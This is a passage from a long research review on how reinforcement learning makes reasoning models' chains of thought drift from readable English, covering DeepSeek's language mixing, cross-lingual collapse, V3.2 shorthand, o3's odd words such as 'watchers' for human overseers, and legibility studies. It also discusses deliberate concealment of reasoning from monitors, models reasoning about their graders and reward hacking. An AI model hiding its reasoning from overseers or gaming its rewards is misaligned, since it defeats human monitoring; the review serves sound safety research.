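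DeepSeek also reports that the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. The supplement suggests that the model mixed them because its pretraining data were mostly in those two languages. After millions of attempts with a weak penalty and no reward for readability, the model had moved to a mixture of the two human languages it knew best. This supports the idea that pretraining holds a model to natural language, although "poor readability" is vague and DeepSeek didn't publish a measure of it. In one set of legibility ratings, R1-Zero scored only slightly below its successor.

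Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches on 500 competition problems. R1-Zero never switched when the problem was in English. It switched in 10.9% of the Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1, which DeepSeek had trained to mix languages less. These counts seem to contradict DeepSeek's account, but R1-Zero stayed in the other language for longer when it switched, so it wrote 0.82% of its text in that language, compared with 0.38% for R1.

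The test may also have understated the mixing. Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token (a word or word fragment), whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with random sampling, which lets less likely outputs appear.

### How DeepSeek made R1 easier to read

For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and added several training stages. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's chains of thought and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting more. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, translated mixed reasoning into the language of the question, and people then checked the results.

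DeepSeek gave R1 a readable style mainly to please users. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this humanlike style may lead people to trust the model too much, and says the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. R1's readable style is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

After supervised training on these examples came reinforcement learning with an additional language-consistency reward:

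$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. If 10% of the words are in the wrong language, the total falls by 0.1. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, mixing that much increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

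DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 new reasoning examples, from which it removed wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. It trained the base model again on these and about 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that included the language reward.

The reward checks the language of each word but not whether the words make sense together. "Ear illusions", a phrase that Sullivan and Koller quote from GPT-5's reasoning, would get the full reward because both words are English. The reward can therefore keep a model from switching to Chinese without preventing words from changing their meaning.

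*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance. Other researchers often cite this as a sign that mixing languages helps a model think, but the evidence is weaker than those citations suggest. DeepSeek ran the comparison on a separate model with 7 billion parameters, which it had trained on R1's data. This model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Its mathematics scores were about the same either way, and only its coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

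### Whether mixing languages helps a model reason

If mixing Chinese and English makes a model more accurate, reinforcement learning has produced a way of reasoning that works better than ordinary text in one language, and more training might push the model further in that direction. If not, the mixing may be harmless drift.

Li and colleagues found the most mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It switched languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems, compared with 14.8% for the pretrained model behind it and 8.8% for a version trained to follow instructions. In a much smaller model, mixing increased steadily during reinforcement learning. When that model made several attempts at the same question, the mixed-language attempts were more accurate, so training reinforced them. Because these comparisons were within a single question, differences in difficulty can't explain the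 result.

Most of QwQ's language switches were ones a bilingual mathematician might make. It used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, it wrote "undefined", which takes one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

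Li and colleagues tested whether the mixing mattered by blocking every English word while the model reasoned about Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the competition problems but rose on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. They also trained a small program to predict whether switching languages would help, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

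Blocking words is a crude test because the model had never practised without its English terms, so some of the 5.6-point loss may come from the unfamiliar restriction. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in the Latin alphabet alone, in Chinese characters alone, and in both, using logic puzzles with prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Allowing both was no better than allowing one. Together, these results suggest that switching helps when a model knows a term or a type of problem better in the other language, but not that a mixture of English and Chinese is better for reasoning than either language alone.

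### The pull towards English

Studies of less common languages show a much stronger effect. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) translated a set of school arithmetic problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, then used them to train three small models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, one language at a time. The models were OLMo 2, trained almost entirely on English, and versions of Llama and Qwen, trained on more languages. The researchers wanted each model to reason in the language of the problem, and they measured what share of its words were in that language.

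The clearest case was Llama on Ukrainian problems. Between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, its reasoning switched almost completely from Ukrainian to English while its accuracy rose sharply. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse, a model's return to the language that dominated its pretraining.

OLMo 2 collapsed in all five languages, but Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. In the other eight of the fifteen runs, at least 82% of the words stayed in the intended language. Larger models followed the same pattern, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 collapsing in both languages tested, Chinese and Korean, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama in neither.

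Training on harder problems could sharply reduce a model's use of Korean. Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean when it trained only on school arithmetic. When harder problems were added, that share fell to 14.5%, while the model's accuracy on a separate set of competition problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Supervised training on Korean solutions to the same mixture kept 96.8% of the words in Korean but reached only 30.9% accuracy on the competition problems. This fits Sullivan and Koller's distinction between training that copies examples and training that rewards only the outcome.

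The models shifted to English because their own attempts occasionally used it, and those attempts succeeded more often. When the researchers prevented English in the attempts or made it less rewarding, the collapse into English mostly stopped. The table shows Llama's results on the Ukrainian arithmetic problems.

| Training method | Correct answers | Words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 82.9% |
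| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Attempts at least half in English discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Unlikely words excluded from attempts | 64.2% | 81.9% |

Keeping the reasoning in Ukrainian eliminated about 40% to 50% of the improvement from training. This is a much larger loss than DeepSeek reported for its own language reward. The difference makes sense because DeepSeek asked its model to use either Chinese or English, both of which it knew well.

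Excluding unlikely words from the model's attempts is especially informative because it left the reward unchanged. The model could choose only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%. English would still have earned a higher reward, but the model rarely produced it, so training had little English to reinforce. A small change in how a model explores can therefore determine whether it switches to another language.

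In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse finished models perform when they switch the language they think in. They assembled 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages, and tested six reasoning models, four of which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The models often ignored a request to think in a particular language. When asked to think in French, one with 32 billion parameters almost always thought in English, and the full-sized R1 had the same problem. When asked to think in Japanese, the 32-billion-parameter model often thought in Chinese.

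Qi and colleagues then wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning themselves, stating in the requested language that it would think in that language. On AIME problems, this raised the share of answers with reasoning in the right language from 46.3% to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on graduate-level science questions, from 40.3% to 33.4%. On school arithmetic it rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%, so a less familiar language seems to matter mainly when the problem is hard. Further training on as few as 100 examples in a language made a smaller model more likely to use that language, but also reduced its accuracy.

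Even with DeepSeek's language reward, R1 still tends to use English and Chinese when reasoning about questions in other languages. Wang and colleagues measured how much R1 mixes languages, with zero meaning that every line of its reasoning is in the same language. R1 scored 0.02 on English puzzles and 0.08 on Chinese ones, but 0.48 on French ones. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only Chinese and English questions, so it never rewarded R1 for staying in French.

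The preference can also pass from one model to another. Wang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model mixed languages about three times as much after DeepSeek trained it on R1's reasoning data, which were largely in Chinese and English. Its average mixing score rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

### What a preference for English says about non-human codes

These experiments are good evidence that a model's reasoning tends to shift toward the language that dominates its pretraining data. Models generally reason less accurately in encodings that were rare in that data. A new private code would start with this disadvantage, and a model would have to become very good at using it before it could reason as well in the code as in English.

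But the experiments compare only human languages, and English was already the better choice in the cases of collapse. When Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, it moved to a language in which it could already solve the problems. The southern railways had a similar advantage when they changed their gauge, because most of the national network already used the new one. A model switching to a non-human code would have no such advantage. The experiments therefore don't show that a model could switch to a private code as easily as to English, or that its attraction to English would keep it from adopting a code that worked better.

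The Ukrainian result is also a warning that a model can quickly abandon the language it starts with. Before training, Llama wrote about 83% of its words in Ukrainian. Within a few hundred steps it had almost stopped using Ukrainian, even though its prompts were still in that language. Its initial use of Ukrainian did little to prevent the switch once a more successful alternative appeared among its attempts. English is safer because the model is so skilled in it, but would become less safe if the model became equally skilled in something else.

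### Shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

A model's reasoning can also become hard to follow even when it stays in English. In 2026 an independent researcher examined the chains of thought of DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate endless new puzzles of this kind, so the model is unlikely to have seen any particular one.

V3.2 usually begins a puzzle in nearly complete sentences. Later in the same chain of thought, it drops verbs and writes clipped notes. It uses forms of "to be" less often and omits spaces after punctuation, as in "1,2,3,4". It also shortens the animals' names and occasionally inserts a Chinese phrase such as 至少, "at least".

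The shorthand looks like the start of a private code, and DeepSeek's training may explain why one would develop. V3.2 was trained with a language-consistency reward and a penalty for long chains of thought. The penalty should favour any code that expresses the same reasoning in less text.

The researcher tested this explanation by counting tokens rather than letters. The amount of computation a model does depends on the number of tokens, and a shorter word doesn't always have fewer of them.

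| Full name | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these four abbreviations saves a token, and two of them add one. A later passage took 92 tokens with such abbreviations and 89 with the full names restored. Leaving out vowels saves effort for a person writing by hand, but it saves V3.2 no tokens here. The researcher concluded that the model was imitating the hurried notes that people write while working through a problem.

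A spelling mistake supports this view. One chain of thought contains the Chinese phrase 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would make sense. The last characters of both phrases are pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by its sounds can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from human text. There would be no reason to expect this error in a code that a model had built for efficiency.

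### How much the shorthand study establishes

The token counts are strong evidence against the idea that V3.2 uses these abbreviations because they are efficient. They are weaker evidence about the rest of its shorthand, because leaving out "is" and "the" normally does save tokens and the researcher didn't test those omissions. The length penalty may therefore have encouraged a terse style that the model had learned from people's notes, and the abbreviations that save no tokens may have come with it. In that case both explanations are partly right, because pretraining supplied the shorthand and reinforcement learning made it more common.

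The counts also don't rule out language drift, since wording can drift without becoming more useful. Such drift could produce abbreviations that save nothing. Distinguishing imitation from drift would require comparing V3.2's shorthand with human notes and with the model's own chains of thought from earlier in training. If the abbreviations became less like human ones as training continued, that would suggest drift.

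The typing error is limited evidence too. The phrase probably came from human writing, but a model can reuse human phrases in ways that people don't. V3.2 is also a poor test of the effect of outcome rewards alone, because DeepSeek rewarded it for staying in one language. The researcher had a similar impression of several developers' open models after reading hundreds of their chains of thought, but read them informally and without a fixed scale.

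The most important objection is that even if V3.2's shorthand is entirely human in origin, it could still be unreadable, as people's private notes can be. A shopping list that says "M – not the blue, 2 if Sat" is in English, but another reader can't tell what M is or why Saturday matters, because that information is in the author's memory. A chain of thought can develop the same problem when later lines depend on abbreviations and assumptions that the model never wrote out.

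In its puzzles, V3.2 writes down which abbreviation stands for which animal, so a patient reader can follow the reasoning and the shorthand isn't a serious problem yet. But a monitor needs to understand the reasoning, and reasoning that imitates human notes may still be hard to understand.

### Lojban and the case against invented languages

The same researcher offers a broader reason to doubt that models will invent languages, which is that people rarely solve problems that way. Lojban, a language enthusiasts designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary speech, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. When people need a better way to express something, they usually add a notation to a language they already have, as mathematicians did for calculus. A good essayist can also say much more in a paragraph of English than a typical chain of thought does, so a model under pressure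 to be brief could become far more concise while still writing in English.

However, Lojban's failure has at least two possible explanations. It may offer little help with difficult problems, or it may be useful but have too few speakers. Someone who thinks in Lojban still has to read, teach and publish in other languages. As with Dvorak's keyboard, we can't tell which explanation is right from how few people switched. Only the first would apply to a model's private reasoning, since the model doesn't need other people to read it.

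A person must study a new language deliberately for months or years, but training adjusts how a model uses all of its words as a by-product of improving its answers, so the model can develop a new usage without a separate effort to invent one. Human languages are also seldom invented. They change gradually, especially when groups of speakers lose contact, even though the speakers in each group still need to understand one another. When training rewards only outcomes, only the model has to understand its chain of thought.

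Notation is a more helpful comparison, but not an entirely reassuring one. The digits 0 to 9 greatly improved written calculation without replacing Italian or German, though anyone who hadn't learned them couldn't follow the calculations. If models follow this pattern, their reasoning will keep its English grammar and most of its English words while adding symbols and special terms. Merchants could learn the digits from teachers and manuals, whereas people could learn a model's notation only if the model explained it or somebody worked it out.

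## OpenAI's o3 and the dispute over its unreadable vocabulary

A patient reader can follow DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand, but researchers have so far been unable to interpret parts of the reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI normally keeps its models' full chains of thought private, but that September its researchers and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, published a set of excerpts. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" appear in them where they make no obvious sense, sometimes ten or more times in a row.

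The excerpts are the best-known sign that a leading model's reasoning can drift far from ordinary English. People who have studied them disagree about whether outcome-based training normally causes this drift or whether OpenAI's training of o3 was flawed.

### How often o3 uses its odd words

The researchers found the words by comparing their frequency in o3's reasoning with their frequency in web text from around 2017:

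$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of words in the chains of thought}}{\text{share of words in web text}}$$

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous researcher 1a3orn (2025) reports that o3 uses "marinade" on science questions 8,344 times as often as people use it online. On questions that test whether the model behaves as its developer intends, the ratio is 6,943. The highest ratio for "overshadow" is about 60,000.

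The ratios are so large partly because the words are rare online. If "marinade" makes up one in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 means that o3 wrote it about once in every 120 words. If it makes up one in ten million, o3 wrote it about once in every 1,200. Either rate would be very strange in answers to science questions. But a few chains of thought that repeat the word hundreds of times could account for much of the total, so we can't tell from the ratio how many chains contain it.

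The method also can't detect when a familiar word has taken on a new meaning, so someone has to read the text. According to The Decoder, some of o3's terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to refer to breaking rules. "Illusions" and "overshadow" changed their meaning from one passage to the next.

Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares o3's style to Llanito, a blend of Spanish and English from Gibraltar. Its speakers use whichever word fits best from either language, which is convenient for them but confuses everyone else. The comparison works well for "watchers", which a newcomer could learn like any other jargon, but less well for "illusions", which may have no settled meaning.

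### Shifts in meaning before safety training

OpenAI first trained o3 with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, then gave it safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how snapshots from part of the first stage used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios. The model rarely used these words at first. As training continued, it used them more often, and they more often referred to whatever was observing or grading the model from outside the scenario.

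In a story about a basketball game, for example, "scoreboard" might have its ordinary meaning. If the model instead uses it to mean the program that will mark its answer, a reader could easily miss the change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out.

Over the same period, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded. This may explain part of the shift, because the model had more occasion to use any word that could refer to a grader. A person might use "scoreboard" in the same way. 1a3orn thinks that giving old words slightly more technical meanings is far from inventing a language. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research replies that the changes in o3 go well beyond that.

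The word "Redwood" better shows how a shift in meaning can mislead a reader. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly identified the situation as a test but attributed the test to Redwood. METR treated this as a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that it may not be one, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Someone who took the word literally might conclude that the model had misidentified the tester, when the word may only have meant "a safety test".

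The long repetitions seem to have a different origin. Schoen later reported that phrases like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in the snapshots from before OpenAI's safety training, which included supervised training on chains of thought. To Schoen's surprise, the safety training seems to have greatly increased the repetition. Schoen says that without the repetitions, the reasoning is more like the hurried notes people type on their phones, which others might be unable to read, than like an alien language.

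This distinction matters because the repetitions are the most famous feature of o3's reasoning but probably not a direct result of outcome rewards. The evidence for the distinction is limited because OpenAI has released only a few complete chains of thought from the earlier stage. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read them and agreed that the repetitions were missing, but still found them much harder to follow than the reasoning of any other company's model, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

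The effect of safety training is also a reason for caution about supervised training as a remedy. Supervised training makes a model's reasoning readable only if the examples are readable and resemble the problems the model will face later. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's examples met both conditions without seeing them.

### Whether the odd words help o3 reason

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, which could operate together, and suggests evidence that would help to distinguish them.

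| Possible cause | How it would work | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | New usage makes reasoning more efficient | Removing the odd words greatly reduces accuracy |
| Accidental by-product | Training reinforces useless words that accompany good reasoning | Removing them has little or no effect |
| Clearing the mind | Filler helps the model leave a repetitive line of thought | They come in long runs, and removing them reduces accuracy somewhat |
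| Deliberate concealment | The model hides its reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Random drift | Nothing keeps the wording in place | Requiring ordinary language doesn't reduce accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned habits interfere with each other | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

The figures for "marinade" count against deliberate concealment. The word was 20% more common on science questions than on the alignment tests, where a model would have more reason to hide something.

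DeepSeek's scoring rule shows how an accidental by-product could arise, although OpenAI may use a different rule. In the earlier example, each of the 4 correct attempts scores about +1.73 and each of the 12 wrong ones about −0.58. Suppose "illusions" has no effect on accuracy and appears in one of the correct attempts and three of the wrong ones. The scores cancel out (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0), so training doesn't change how often the word appears. But if the word appears by chance in three of the correct attempts and three of the wrong ones, the total is about +3.5, and training makes it more common even though it didn't improve accuracy.

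Over many problems, this kind of luck tends to average out, leaving only random drift. A useless word becomes steadily more common only if it is consistently correlated with success. This could happen if the model tends to lapse into filler after long, careful reasoning, and careful reasoning tends to succeed.

To see whether o3 understood its own vocabulary, nostalgebraist gave it a string of words it often used and asked it to think about them until it worked out what they meant. The model counted the letters in each word, turned the counts into other letters and tried the first letters of synonyms. Then it looped, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times. It never connected the phrase it was analysing with the similar text it was producing.

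This is good evidence that the loop wasn't an efficient way to reason. Schoen objects that a model may still use words in its own chain of thought even if it can't explain them when they appear in a prompt. People also rely on habits they can't explain. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the words are useful elsewhere.

Schoen agrees that the long repetitions almost certainly serve no purpose, but thinks some other uses of the same words are functional. In "watchers might check", for instance, the unusual term is the subject of the sentence, and deleting it would remove part of the thought. Nostalgebraist accepts that the useless repetitions lie on a spectrum with uses that are more plausibly helpful. They disagree mainly about why o3 writes this way and whether other models would do the same.

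### Jose's ratings of other models

If outcome-based training normally makes reasoning unreadable, other companies' models should also produce unreadable reasoning. Arun Jose tested this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). For R1, the model attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, with the answer choices removed, and GPT-4o rated how hard its reasoning was to read.

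R1-Zero's average score was 4.59 and R1's was 4.30. Alibaba's QwQ scored 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output scored about 3.3. In the paper, 29.4% of R1's chains of thought scored above 7, and some were complete gibberish. These results seemed to show that unreadable reasoning was common outside OpenAI.

Nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault in the copy of R1 that Jose had used. Anyone can run R1, and this copy was hosted by the company Targon. A badly configured copy can produce strings of unrelated words in both its answers and its reasoning. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test using Jose's code and a different host, Novita.

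| R1 on the same questions | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the reasoning from Novita's copy scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where Targon's copy had averaged at least 7, Targon's copy answered wrongly 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Some of that gap may come from choosing questions on which Targon's copy had done especially badly. But Novita's copy was also more accurate overall, so damage to that copy is unlikely to explain why its reasoning was readable.

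Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper didn't adequately support some of its claims. The rerun covers only R1, so the scores for R1-Zero and QwQ could still be right. Jose thought the QwQ results were less likely to depend on the host, but wasn't confident. Until someone repeats the R1-Zero and QwQ tests, they are weak evidence that unreadable reasoning is common.

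The ratings also cover only one sense of "legibility". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that some researchers use the word for whether a person can follow the reasoning, which is what Jose's AI judge estimated, while others use it for how well a weaker checker can use the reasoning to reject a bad response. Jose later heard that the judge had rated some readable but difficult passages as illegible. A judge like this might also give a good score to a sentence about "watchers" or "Redwood", because the English is clear even if the meaning has changed.

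Jose also tested whether illegible passages help a model reach the right answer. In one test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall relationship to accuracy. Before the paper came out, Jose expected that removing the odd words would reduce accuracy, though not by much. Such a loss would be hard to interpret, since a model may do worse simply because it isn't used to working without those words.

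Rewriting the passages in plain language is a better test, because it keeps whatever meaning they have. According to Schoen, Jose found that this sometimes restored the model's performance. If so, some passages contained useful reasoning that ordinary English could have expressed just as well. The result is tentative because the hosting problem may have affected these tests too.

### The default or an outlier

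Schoen's main claim is that under outcome-based training, the meanings of words will shift significantly unless a developer acts to prevent it. Schoen worries that people will gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad plan when they read one, but doesn't predict a completely new language or that every model will repeat itself like o3. Schoen thinks easy remedies probably exist, but doubts that companies will apply them carefully.

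Human languages provide some support for this view. Andresen observes that modern readers can't understand the English of King Alfred's time, although every generation in between understood its parents and children. The Old English word *gesælig*, which meant something like "blessed", slowly became "silly". Speakers had to understand one another, which slowed the change. A chain of thought has no human listener, so its words could change faster.

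Schoen also mentions a report from researchers at Meta, quoted in the discussion below 1a3orn's post. The researchers observed that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can become more common later if a few attempts containing it succeed, especially in software engineering. This is independent evidence that outcome rewards can reinforce unreadable text, although it doesn't show that they usually do.

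Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think o3 is an outlier. More capable models from other companies and many open models reason in text much closer to ordinary English. On one chemistry question, R1 rambled about whether it had misread the name of a compound, but every sentence made sense. On the same question, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted." If the strange words were necessary for strong performance, we would expect the stronger models to use them too. Nostalgebraist therefore considers them an accidental result of a poorly constrained training process.

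This argument shows that a model doesn't need o3's vocabulary to reason well, but Schoen never claimed that it did. Readable models are evidence against Schoen's view only if their developers didn't train them to reason readably, and outsiders rarely know whether they did. Google, xAI and others may have trained their models on carefully edited reasoning, or rewarded a clear style, without publishing the details.

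Anthropic's Claude models are a less useful test than they first seemed of whether reasoning stays readable without direct rewards for how it is written. Anthropic said it stopped using such rewards from Claude 4.5 onwards, and the models' reasoning remained readable. Nostalgebraist took this as a sign that a model that starts out readable can stay readable by itself. It later emerged that the system grading the answers had accidentally received the chains of thought during some of the training of several recent models, so the reward may have influenced their wording. These models had also learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had rewarded directly.

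Nostalgebraist complains that no observation could count against Schoen's position, because Schoen treats unreadable reasoning as support and attributes readable reasoning to unknown interventions. The criticism is fair when nobody knows how a model was trained. But Schoen makes a similar complaint about the other side, which can attribute any strange new model to another flaw in its training. Both views become testable only when a developer publishes how it trained the model.

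The best-documented large model is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any reward for readability. Its reasoning became hard to read, but nobody has reported anything like "marinade" or "illusions" in it. This suggests that outcome-based training can make reasoning less readable without producing o3's vocabulary. The lack of such reports is weaker evidence that R1-Zero's words kept their meanings. Even researchers looking for changes in meaning like the one in "scoreboard" had trouble finding them in o3, and a reader who finds R1-Zero's reasoning mostly normal could easily miss similar ones.

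The dispute therefore concerns two kinds of drift that may have different causes. The evidence supports nostalgebraist and 1a3orn on o3's most bizarre features, especially its repetitions, which aren't necessary for good reasoning or typical of other models. Schoen's narrower claim about gradual shifts in meaning remains plausible, and informal impressions of readability can't refute it.

### The same words in later OpenAI models

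Some of o3's vocabulary has reappeared in later models. In November 2025 METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's work, including its reasoning, and found several cases of "non-standard language". One came from reasoning about whether to skip a check on some computer programs, given the risk that a few might be invalid because of "code illusions". Here "illusions" seems to mean something like a false appearance of working, so this use is easier to understand than most of o3's. METR had earlier found similar language in GPT-5, which is also the source of Sullivan and Koller's example "Ear illusions".

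It is less clear whether the reasoning of OpenAI's models is becoming easier to read. Andresen thinks that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each more legible than the last, and suspects that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. METR found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less non-standard language than GPT-5, but thought the two models' reasoning was similar overall and warned that the sample was very small.

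A later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, instead mixed foreign words into its English reasoning. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. These words often made sense in the middle of an English sentence, much like the Chinese phrases in the reasoning of DeepSeek's models. They were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

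Later models may have inherited the recurring words from o3. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which they train the model on curated text that can include reasoning written by earlier models. If OpenAI used o3's chains of thought at this stage, the next model would have learned o3's vocabulary before its own reinforcement learning began. 1a3orn thinks this is likely, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The models may also resemble one another because OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or trained them in similar ways.

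For either reason, the later models are not independent evidence of what outcome-based training does. If GPT-5 learned "illusions" from o3, then only o3 developed the word on its own. 1a3orn therefore counts all of OpenAI's strange reasoning as a single piece of evidence.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned one of these creatures.

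Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other styles. The other third of the mentions came from styles in which no reward had favoured goblins. OpenAI explained that a rewarded habit can spread through later training, particularly if developers reuse the model's outputs as examples. OpenAI removed the faulty reward, but Engadget reports that the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

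The goblins are only a partial parallel, because the reward behind them judged style directly, which outcome-based training doesn't do. But once a habit is in the text that a developer uses to train the next model, it can spread in the same way, whatever caused it. Goblins are also much easier to notice than a changed meaning of "scoreboard", yet OpenAI took several model releases to trace them.

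### How lock-in can preserve a dialect

The forces that keep a model reasoning in English do so by keeping it close to what it has already learned, so if it has learned a dialect, they can preserve that dialect instead.

Suppose a developer mid-trains a new model on reasoning from an older one, and the new model writes in the older one's dialect 95% of the time. The log-odds of the dialect against plain English are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The developer then uses this model as the reference for a KL penalty with β = 0.01 during reinforcement learning. By the earlier formula, plain English becomes as common as the dialect only if its success rate is higher by 0.01 × 2.9 = 0.029, or about three percentage points. If the two styles work equally well, the model still uses the dialect 95% of the time after training.

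Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the model back towards the dialect, but the model still starts out writing only one attempt in twenty in plain English. Training therefore has fewer chances to reinforce the plainer style, even if that style works slightly better. The dialect benefits from having been learned first, as QWERTY did.

A developer could stop the vocabulary from being passed on by filtering strange reasoning out of the training examples. This is easy if only some examples contain it. If nearly all do, a strict filter leaves too little to train on, and a loose one lets the vocabulary through. Filtering for odd words would also miss ordinary words used with new meanings.

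A model could also translate the old reasoning into plain English, acting as a gateway between the two styles. The translator would need to understand the dialect, but o3 failed to explain its own words, which suggests that even the model that writes a dialect may not be able to translate it. o3 might do better with whole passages, which provide context, than with the isolated string that nostalgebraist gave it.

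A dialect like o3's is still much less locked in than English. A model learns English from an enormous amount of human text and needs it for its answers, while the dialect depends mainly on one company's collection of reasoning examples, which the company can replace without persuading anyone else to switch. OpenAI also keeps o3's full reasoning private, which makes it hard for other companies to train on and may help explain why o3's strangest words have stayed mostly within OpenAI's models. If a company released a large public dataset written in such a dialect, other developers might build on it, and the dialect would then be much harder to remove.

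## A controlled test of language drift in small models

The dispute over o3 is hard to settle because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training copies of one small model in two different ways and comparing how they reason. Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, did this in October 2026 and also proved three theorems about how far each kind of training lets a model drift.

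### Earlier experiments on drift

Researchers studied language drift before reasoning models existed. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. A speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to identify which one. Both earned a reward if the listener chose correctly. When the speaker started with no knowledge of English and learned alongside its listener, the pair succeeded 98% of the time on the harder scenes, while people who read the same messages did no better than chance.

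Another speaker first learned to write captions from human examples. After further training on the reward alone, it wrote messages like "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. A KL penalty kept the messages closer to English, but people reading them chose the right scene only 69% of the time, compared with 78% for the captions the speaker wrote before reward training.

In a further test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. It once chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener picked correctly because the two networks had given the sentence an extra meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues called this pragmatic drift. The example shows that a message can carry a private meaning even when every sentence is true and in ordinary English. However, these networks learned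 a code because training rewarded them when the listener understood the speaker, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought for itself.

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) rewarded GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) for simple features, such as using the word "amazing" or sounding positive. The model soon produced these features, but its output became much less varied and very different from the original model's. A KL penalty limited the change but did not fully preserve the variety. Sullivan and Koller treat such cases as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a crude scoring rule, and exclude them from their study because they were looking for new usage that is internally coherent.

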